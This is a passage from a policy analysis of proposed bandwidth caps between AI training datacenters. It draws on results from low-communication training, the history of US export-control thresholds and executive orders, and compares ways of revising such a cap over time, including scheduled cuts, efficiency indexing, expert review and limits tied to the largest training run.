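The loss in quality is small but grows with the number of sites. Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, using the model's average error in predicting text:

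| Parameters | Two sites | Four sites | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Small percentages can matter because reducing the error a little takes a lot of extra computation. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one large site for the same result, so together they would match a single site with more than 12 times the compute of each.

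The loss shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters, but whether it disappears is less clear. Charles and colleagues fitted curves for four-site and ordinary training that meet at about 4 billion parameters, so training across four sites should have been slightly better at 10 billion. In the actual runs, it was 0.18% worse at 4 billion and 0.29% worse at 10 billion. The larger runs used predicted settings instead of individually tuned ones, which may explain part of the difference, but the results are still a reason to be careful about extending the trend to models a hundred times larger.

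Google's 2026 results are similar. A model with 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text tests with eight decoupled groups and 70.1% with ordinary training. On image tests, the decoupled version scored 58.8% and the ordinary one 58.7%. Sparse models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters also performed about equally well with both methods.

Covenant-72B is larger, but the comparison is weaker because nobody trained the same model in the ordinary way. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, scoring 80.6% to Llama 2's 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training data has improved since then, so the training method may have lowered Covenant-72B's scores more than this comparison suggests.

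All of these runs used far less compute than frontier models. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. Even Marin 535B-A23B, an open model that finished training in November 2026, took about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B, judging by the figures in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

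The number of chips differs even more. Twenty participants with eight GPUs each have 160 GPUs in total, while the two-site example has 200,000. With a batch of 60 million tokens and 100 local steps, the two sites would process 6 billion tokens between exchanges, about 25 times as many as all of Covenant-72B's participants combined. None of these experiments tested whether the copies would drift too far apart at that scale.

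Companies that can buy fast links still do. WhiteFibre's two datacenters have 136 Tbps of bandwidth between them, according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). That is about 15 times what ordinary training needs in the two-site example. Developers have had little reason to risk an expensive frontier run on a method that saves bandwidth they can afford, but a link cap would give them a reason to try one.

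### Reinforcement learning across sites

In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute. In INTELLECT-2, a run that improved a 32-billion-parameter model using over 800 machines, generation used four times as much compute as training, according to Epoch AI.

One site can train the model and send new versions of the parameters to other sites, which generate attempts and return them as text. The generating sites don't need to exchange anything with each other. They can work with a version that is two to five steps old, so a new version can arrive while they are still using the previous one. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a system in which each generating machine fetches the newest version on its own, without holding up the others.

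A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is 2 TB, so sending a new version every ten minutes takes 27 Gbps. A generating site with 100,000 accelerators returns about 2.4 Gbps of text, at Cankaya's rate of 1,500 tokens per second per GPU and two bytes per token. Even without compression, both figures are far below the 8.9 Tbps for ordinary training.

Researchers have since found that most of the 2 TB is unnecessary. Each step of reinforcement learning changes parameters so slightly that their values, stored in 16 bits, often stay the same. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this to using 16-bit numbers with small training steps, and reports a live test over the public internet. *AuroraRL* (2026) found the same pattern in several model families.

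A site can therefore send only the parameters that changed, and the receiver can reconstruct the new version exactly. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SparseRL-Sync* that this cuts the data about 100-fold when 99% of the parameters stay the same. The 27 Gbps would then fall to about 0.27 Gbps, and a day's 144 updates would total less than one and a half complete copies of the model.

The saving depends on how many parameters stay the same between updates, and more of them change when sites send updates less often. The tests also used fairly small models. *AReaL-DTE* (2026), for example, used models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters to measure how link speed affects the time lost to updates. But reinforcement learning would fit within most proposed limits even without this saving.

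The traffic depends on the size of the model and how often it changes, not on the number of accelerators, so the forms of limit affect it differently than they affect ordinary training:

- A fixed limit of 100 Gbps on everything a site sends would let the training site supply three generating sites with full copies every ten minutes, or about 370 with only the changes.
- A limit of 10 Mbps per accelerator would let a training site with 100,000 accelerators supply 37 sites with full copies, or about 3,700 with only the changes.
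- A limit on each pair of sites would not restrict the number of generating sites at all, as long as one update fits through each link.
- A distance-dependent limit would matter only if it made long links extremely slow, because generating sites can tolerate delays of several minutes.

If generation takes four-fifths of the compute, a training site at the legal ceiling could use four more sites of the same size for generation and run five times as much reinforcement learning as the ceiling was supposed to allow. The training site would send out copies of the model and receive text, and a link cap has to permit the same kinds of traffic for ordinary service.

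Splitting the training part is harder. Four trainers exchanging uncompressed 32-bit gradients for a 32-billion-parameter model move hundreds of gigabytes per round. The bounds for ordinary training apply to this exchange.

### Sparser models and faster chips

Other trends increase the bandwidth that training needs. Developers keep adding parameters that are inactive for most tokens but that sites must still synchronize. A better way of dividing work among chips let Marin's developers enlarge their model from 360 to 535 billion parameters while keeping about 23 billion active (Wojdyla, 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*). If the model were trained across sites, that change alone would increase the required bandwidth by about half.

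Marin has 23 times as many total parameters as active ones, and its batch size was 46 million tokens throughout training. At the two sites in the example, training such a model in the ordinary way would require 269 Tbps, 30 times as much as the dense model would. After a 400-fold reduction, it would still require about 670 Gbps.

Pipeline parallelism would again be a partial way around the limit, and researchers have also found ways to compress its traffic. Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a method that shrinks the intermediate results by a factor of up to 100, according to Epoch AI. A 100-fold reduction would cut the bandwidth needed in the earlier sparse example from 85 Tbps to 0.85 Tbps.

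Faster chips also raise the bandwidth requirement, because they leave less time for each exchange. But hardware has improved by tens of percent a year, while training methods reduced traffic by a factor of hundreds in about two years, so a regulator can't count on faster chips to offset the next improvement in methods.

### Whether a bandwidth limit is still worth having

Many researchers doubt that bandwidth will hold back training for long. Epoch AI reviewed over 100 papers and concluded that training a frontier-scale model over the internet is probably feasible. In May 2026, Rahman found that latency mattered little and considered bandwidth caps on ordinary internet connections a weak measure.

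Epoch AI nevertheless expects volunteer projects that train models over the internet to stay behind the frontier this decade, because they will struggle to gather enough chips. A regulator who wants to limit large companies can't rely on that shortage, because a company with two sites of 100,000 accelerators already has the chips and could use the methods that volunteers have tested.

A limit can still be strict enough to slow training even with these methods. The table gives the training speed of two linked sites with 100,000 accelerators each, as a multiple of one fully busy site's speed. A limit of 1 Tbps corresponds to 10 Mbps per accelerator. The sparse model has Marin's proportions and batch size, and the speeds don't account for any loss in quality.

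| Training method | 1 Tbps | 100 Gbps | 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, ordinary training | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Dense model, 400 times less traffic | 2 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Dense model, Covenant-72B's settings | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sparse model, 400 times less traffic | 2 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Sparse model, Covenant-72B's settings | 2 | 1.6 | 0.02 |

The sceptics are right that a 1 Tbps limit no longer restricts either model once developers use these methods. At 100 Gbps, the outcome depends on the model and the method. At 1 Gbps, linking the sites is worse in every row than using only one of them, although a dense model with Covenant-72B's settings comes within a factor of two of breaking even.

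The strictest published proposal, the Llama-based calculation of 2024, already assumed that such methods would reduce communication 10,000-fold. The Covenant-72B training run has since achieved about a fifth of that reduction by exchanging data less often and compressing it, so the assumption was cautious but not far-fetched.

A limit of 1 Gbps between AI sites would be inconvenient but workable. Copying a 6 TB model would take about 13 hours. Companies would have to send large backups to ordinary storage facilities and keep each user's session at one site. The limit could not apply to answers sent to users.

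Reinforcement learning would largely escape even this limit. At 1 Gbps, a sparse update for a trillion-parameter model takes less than three minutes to send. Returning the generated text at full speed would require 2.4 Gbps, so the generating site would run at about 40% of its speed, or faster if it compressed the text. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would still cover this case, because its definition of a cluster includes chips that work on the same job. But inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing, which they can't learn from a bandwidth meter.

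## How a limit could be revised, and how earlier technical limits aged

A link cap set in 2023 to restrict ordinary training would already be too loose, because newer methods need hundreds of times less bandwidth. Any cap therefore needs a way to be revised. The United States has never had a link cap, but since the 1990s it has written computing speeds and data rates into several other rules, and their history shows how quickly such figures become outdated.

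### Supercomputer export thresholds

Around 1990, American export controls began to rate computers by a score in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The score combined the speeds of a machine's processors and accounted for the links between them. Exporters needed a license to send computers that scored above a threshold to certain countries.

As ordinary computers got faster, the government kept raising the threshold. In January 1996 it raised the level for most exports from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS, as part of a broader relaxation. The number of licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls* by GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress. Congress wrote the 2,000 figure into law in November 1997, though the U.S. Code text also allowed a different level.

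By 2000 the US export-control threshold for computers sold to countries of concern had reached 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), but it applied to single machines. GAO's *Export Controls* explained that year that buyers could reach 70,000 MTOPS by linking uncontrolled computers with readily available parts. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. A ceiling on the size of single datacenters has the same weakness, which is the reason for adding a cap on the links between them.

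In January 2002 the president announced a further increase, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The new threshold was 95 times the 1996 level, an average doubling every 11 months. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO called for a more thorough analysis to justify the change. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO found that the justification for another revision did not fully meet the law's requirements.

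The score itself lasted until April 2006, when the government replaced it with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops, according to the Federal Register (2006). The new formula adds up the weighted speeds of the processors and leaves out the links between them. It was still in use in 2023, when one threshold was about to rise from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops. Each formula has lasted more than 15 years, while the thresholds often lasted only a year or two.

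### Link speeds of exported chips

The closest precedent for a link cap is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule on exports of advanced chips to China. The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. From 21 October 2022, a chip needed a license if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory.
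- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, came to at least 4,800.

An H100 scores about 15,800 on the second test, more than three times the threshold. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing a chip's links while keeping its full computing speed. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which Export Compliance Daily describes as products developed to comply with the controls.

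The rule's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explains that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. From 17 November 2023, the new rule restricted any chip with a score of at least 4,800, whatever the speed of its links. It also restricted chips with a score of at least 1,600 if they had a high performance density, meaning a high score for their area. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from more chips of a smaller size.

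The link test lasted just under 13 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) confirms that the new rule removed this transfer-rate test, and the new criteria don't include one. In one reply to a public comment, however, the Bureau writes that it is keeping the test.

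This failure is weaker evidence against link caps than it might seem. The 600 gigabytes per second counted both directions, so the threshold was 2,400 Gbps each way for a single chip, which is 240,000 times a limit of 10 Mbps per accelerator. Nvidia could go below the threshold and still sell a good training chip, while a developer limited to 10 Mbps per accelerator would have to change its training method. The more useful lesson is that companies can escape a rule that joins two conditions with "and" by avoiding either one. If a law covered only sites that were both large and connected by fast links, operators would choose whichever condition was cheaper to avoid.

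The threshold of 4,800 now restricts exports less than it did. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider licenses case by case for chips going to China or Macau if they score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. It had previously presumed it would refuse these licenses. The rules therefore include a data rate again, this time between a chip and its own memory.

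### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 set interim thresholds of 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 Gbps, and it covered only machines in a single datacenter (Federal Register, 2023). The order required the Secretary of Commerce to write a definition and update it regularly.

The order's definition covered a handful of exceptional clusters in 2023 and would now cover many ordinary ones. It counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a number format. Reaching 10²⁰ in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 100,000 H100s. It takes about 25,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 2,900 at their 4-bit training speed.

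The networking figure excluded very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* noted in 2024 that links between GPUs in a datacenter often exceed 400 Gbps, so nearly any cluster built for large training runs would have met it. But the computing threshold applied only to a "single datacenter", which left a large gap. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each would both have been below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, however fast the fiber between them.

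Another order revoked this one in January 2025, less than 15 months after it took effect, and set no figures of its own.

### A mixed limit for large and small sites

A cap can last longer if it is built from parts that can change separately. Suppose one version lets each site send 10 Gbps plus 10 Mbps per accelerator, and a second version also limits each site's total to 1 Tbps. The table applies both versions to a small site, to one of the sites in the two-site example, and to that same site after it grows tenfold.

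| Site | 10 Gbps + 10 Mbps per accelerator | With a maximum of 1 Tbps | Break-even rate for two such sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accelerators | 20 Gbps | 20 Gbps | 44 Gbps |
| 100,000 accelerators | 1,010 Gbps | 1,000 Gbps | 4,400 Gbps |
| 1,000,000 accelerators | 10,010 Gbps | 1,000 Gbps | 44,000 Gbps |

Two of the large sites would train together at 23% of the speed of one alone, and two of the small ones at 45%. With the fixed part of the limit, a small site can receive a 6 TB model in 40 minutes instead of 80. It could send up to about 216 TB of backups a day.

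The fixed part of the limit also lets very small sites train together. Two sites gain from this if each has fewer than about 290 accelerators, because 10 Gbps is generous at that size. But such a group could never train faster than about 290 accelerators, so it would pose little risk.

If models grew tenfold to 60 TB, the small site would need almost seven hours to receive one. Raising the fixed part to 100 Gbps would cut this to 73 minutes and increase the large site's allowance by only 9%. But pairs of sites with up to 2,900 accelerators each could then gain from joint training. The maximum protects against sites that grow faster than expected.

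None of the three parts responds to better training methods. The regulator still needs a way to lower the limit when those improve.

### Scheduled reductions

Supercomputer thresholds rose because manufacturers wanted to sell faster machines and so had a reason to press for higher limits. A link cap has to fall as training methods improve, and the companies it restricts would have no reason to ask for a lower one. If the law sets one figure and leaves revision to future negotiations, the cap will restrict less over time unless negotiators lower it. A schedule of automatic reductions would lower the cap by default, and operators would have to argue for keeping it where it is.

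It is hard to choose how fast the limit should fall. In this example, the limit on each of the two large sites starts at 1 Tbps and falls tenfold every year. The last two columns give the break-even rate if new methods cut training traffic 20-fold or threefold each year. The 20-fold figure is roughly the pace implied by a 400-fold reduction in two years.

| Time | Limit | Break-even, traffic falls 20-fold a year | Break-even, traffic falls threefold a year |
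|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 Gbps | 4,400 Gbps | 4,400 Gbps |
| After 1 year | 100 Gbps | 220 Gbps | 1,500 Gbps |
| After 2 years | 10 Gbps | 11 Gbps | 490 Gbps |
| After 3 years | 1 Gbps | 0.6 Gbps | 160 Gbps |

If methods improve quickly, the schedule works for two years and then fails. If they improve slowly, the limit after three years is 160 times stricter than it needs to be, and companies have lost most of their bandwidth for little benefit. A gentler schedule that halved the limit every year would fail after about eight months if methods improved quickly, but last almost four years if they improved slowly.

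A schedule also has to stop somewhere, probably around 1 Gbps, because a much lower limit would interfere with copying models and forwarding requests.

### Indexing to measured efficiency

Instead of guessing the pace, a regulator could measure it. Let E be the factor by which the best known method reduces training traffic compared with ordinary data parallelism. The limit would then be

W = W₁ / E,

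where W₁ is the limit that suits ordinary training. With W₁ at 1 Tbps, a 400-fold reduction in traffic would lower the limit to 2.5 Gbps, and the roughly 2,200-fold reduction from Covenant-72B's settings would lower it to about 0.5 Gbps. With a floor of 1 Gbps, the index would stop working as intended once E passed 1,000, although two large sites would not break even until E reached about 4,400.

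No index could make a cap on a site's total outbound traffic effective, because sending answers to users already takes more bandwidth than joint training between sites with the newest methods. Any cap high enough to allow those answers would also allow the training.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a similar adjustment for thresholds on training compute. Models would take a broad set of capability tests, and the threshold would change when a model reached a given score with less compute than before. The paper does not specify which tests to use, and it recommends a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

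For a link cap, a technical body could train the same reference model across two sites several times, using a different link speed each time. It would then derive E from the lowest speed at which the two sites together reached a target quality sooner than one site could alone. The training time would already reflect any loss in quality, since a method that needed extra training to reach the target would take longer.

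The test would cover only methods that the technical body knew about. Publishing a better method would lower everyone's allowance, giving companies another reason to keep their best work secret. The reference model would also be much smaller than a frontier model, and the savings might not carry over. Secret methods make the true E higher than the measured one, while poor scaling makes it lower, so W₁ needs a margin for both.

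### Recalculating from current hardware

Lucid Computing based its cap of 1 Gbps per rack on the heaviest inference traffic it expected, and recommends recalculating the cap from the hardware, models and storage in use at the time.

Suppose a new rack computes twice as fast and serves a model with half as many active parameters. It can read four times as many tokens per second, so the cap would rise to 4 Gbps. Ordinary training on that rack would need only twice the bandwidth if the batch size and the ratio of total to active parameters stayed the same. The updated cap would then be half as strict as the old one.

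This method protects ordinary use well, but it contains nothing that lowers the cap when training methods improve. Lucid Computing separately advises recalculating the slowdown along with the cap and monitoring new training methods continuously. It estimates that a developer confined to capped pods would need at least 350 times as many GPU-hours to train a model ten times larger than today's frontier models. If a later calculation gave a factor of only two or three, lowering the cap would obstruct inference, and regulators would need a different kind of control.

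### When an index reduces uncertainty

Climate economists have studied a very similar choice between absolute caps, which limit a country's emissions to a fixed number of tons, and intensity caps, which limit the tons per unit of economic output. *Absolute versus intensity-based emission caps* (Ellerman and Sue Wing, 2003) shows that the two have identical effects if everyone knows future output and emissions in advance. Fixed and proportional link caps likewise have identical effects on a site whose future size is known.

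Let Y be the limit that will turn out to be right at some future date, and X the index. A fixed limit is set at the expected value of Y. An indexed limit is r × X, with r chosen so that the two limits are equal if everything goes as expected. The variance of the indexed limit's error is

Var(Y − r × X) = Var(Y) + r² × Var(X) − 2r × Cov(Y, X).

The fixed limit's error has variance Var(Y), so the index reduces uncertainty only if

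ρ > ½ × CV(X) / CV(Y).

Here ρ is the correlation between X and Y, and CV is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Newell and Pizer derive essentially this condition in *Indexed regulation* (2008). If X and Y are equally uncertain, ρ must exceed 0.5. If X is at least twice as uncertain as Y, no correlation is high enough, and following the index only adds noise. Newell and Pizer found that indexing emission caps to economic output would beat fixed caps for only about half of the 19 largest emitters.

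For a link cap, let Y be the break-even rate. Y is proportional to c/M, where c is the compute at each site and M combines batch size, local steps, compression and sparsity into one measure of how little bandwidth a training method needs. These quantities can change by large factors, so the test is easier to apply to their logarithms. Indexing the cap to compute then helps only if, when c is slightly higher than expected, M is on average higher by less than half that percentage. For example, if sites have 10% more compute than expected, M must on average be less than about 5% higher than expected.

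Larger batches alone use up about half of that margin. When developers scale models and data together, a 16-fold increase in compute doubles the critical batch size, so 10% more compute allows a batch about 2.4% larger. The rest depends on whether research on training methods speeds up when companies build more compute, which seems likely because the same investment pays for both.

Suppose a regulator's forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 3 for compute and a factor of 10 for M, where a typical error is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the typical error in the limit, first if the two forecast errors are independent and then if their correlation is 0.5.

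| What the limit follows | Independent surprises | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed limit) | Factor of 13 | Factor of 7 |
| Compute | Factor of 10 | Factor of 10 |
| M, measured perfectly | Factor of 3 | Factor of 3 |
| M, measured with a typical error of a factor of 4 | Factor of 6 | Factor of 6 |
| Compute and M, with the same measurement error | Factor of 4 | Factor of 4 |

In the first case, indexing the limit to compute helps slightly, but even a poor measurement of M helps more than a perfect count of accelerators. In the second case, indexing to compute does harm, because the effects of larger sites and better methods partly cancel out, which favors a fixed limit. A poor measurement of M still does slightly better than a fixed limit in that case.

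These error sizes are made up, and replacing them with real ones would take years of measurements. A regulator would need the break-even rate for the best available method at equal quality, the compute at large sites, and forecasts of both to compare with the actual values. DiLoCo dates from 2023, so there are too few years of history to tell a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.8.

Ordinary traffic is much easier to study. Meters at a hundred datacenters could show within months how closely the traffic from answering users scales with the number of accelerators. Compute may therefore be a good index of the bandwidth users need, even if it is a poor index of the bandwidth that makes joint training worthwhile.

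### Review by a technical body

Some changes won't fit any formula, so a law could also let experts revise the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that an expert panel meet regularly and that a regulator have the power to act quickly. Its model is the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update compute thresholds without full approval by Parliament.

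The chip rules show what such a body can contribute. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 relevant public comments, covering 78 topics, on its October 2022 rule. One commenter pointed out that the rule did not define an "operation", although its main threshold counted them. Another asked how to add up the transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs. The agency worked with a technical advisory committee on a clearer formula. A link cap would raise similar questions, such as whether W includes error correction, retransmitted packets and spare fibers that carry no traffic.

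*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is probably right that setting proper limits requires knowing developers' constraints and latest methods. Developers would therefore have to take part, but they would also benefit from a loose limit. Separate auditors could help manage this conflict of interest, as GAO did when it examined the reasons for raising supercomputer thresholds. But GAO's repeated criticism suggests that a duty to justify changes doesn't guarantee good justifications.

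Revisions can also come too slowly. When a commenter on the chip rule asked for longer notice before such rules took effect, the agency replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. Under a link cap, a developer could use such a delay to finish a joint training run. The run in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt plan takes 100 days, so it would fit within six months' notice. The 30 days' notice that the agency usually chose in 2023 would cover less than a third of the run.

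Making the limit easier to tighten than to loosen could reduce the influence of companies and governments. The technical body could lower the limit on its own, down to an agreed floor, but raising it would require every party's consent. Countries might refuse to sign such a treaty if they expected a limit at the floor to hurt their companies.

### Limits that follow the frontier

Regulators can also define a threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A threshold that covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would capture a steadier number of models, with median forecasts of 14 to 16 new ones a year.

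A link cap could be tied to the largest declared training run by letting linked sites train together at no more than a tenth of that run's speed. If the run used a million accelerators, linked sites could train as fast as 100,000 accelerators, which corresponds to a limit of about 4.4 Tbps on each site's total traffic for ordinary training. If the largest run doubled in size, the limit would rise to 8.9 Tbps.

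A limit set relative to the largest training run suits a government that wants to watch the leading developers without burdening everyone else, but not one that considers models above a certain capability dangerous, because it would let every group of sites pass that level a few years after the leader. If a treaty halted all frontier training, the largest run would stop growing and the relative limit would become fixed.

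It would also give the leading company influence over its competitors. A developer could raise everyone's limit by declaring a larger run, or keep the limit low by underreporting the compute it used. An index based on the average of several large runs would be harder to manipulate, but inspectors would have to verify the compute used in each.

### The cost of changing the number

The main objection to all these methods is that a moving limit is harder to negotiate and check. Countries that agree on 100 Gbps know what they are giving up. With an index, they have to agree on the formula, the test and who runs it without knowing what limit will result. A country with many small sites would prefer a different formula from a country with a few large sites, and either might later dispute a measurement that went against it.

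Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. One commenter on the 2022 chip rule complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed but simplified the calculation. An operator with sites in ten countries would find it easier to comply with one published number, updated on a known date, than to work out its own limit from a formula.

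If the limit changed over time, inspectors would need to know which limit applied on each day, and they could not rely on slow equipment installed once and left in place. If the limit fell from 1 Tbps to 700 Gbps, an operator with 800 Gbps channels would have to replace its equipment or add a limiter that inspectors trust. Changing the limit by a factor of ten each time would be simpler to enforce, because standard network equipment comes in speeds of 1, 10 and 100 Gbps. At each step, inspectors could watch the operator replace the old parts and take them away.

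*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the ease of changing limits as both an advantage and a weakness. Governments could relax the limits if large training runs became safe, and a country that left the treaty would not be left with permanently restricted chips. But a new government could also easily break the agreement, and the paper cites the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as an example. Limits built into chips at the factory would be harder to abandon, but lowering them would mean replacing the chips.

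A fixed number reviewed every year or two avoids much of this complexity and would probably be enough in slower-moving fields. In AI training, a 20-fold improvement in one year would exceed a cap's fivefold margin before the first annual review. A regulator who prefers fixed numbers would therefore have to set the initial cap well below the break-even rate, or allow emergency reviews whenever the reference test shows a large improvement.
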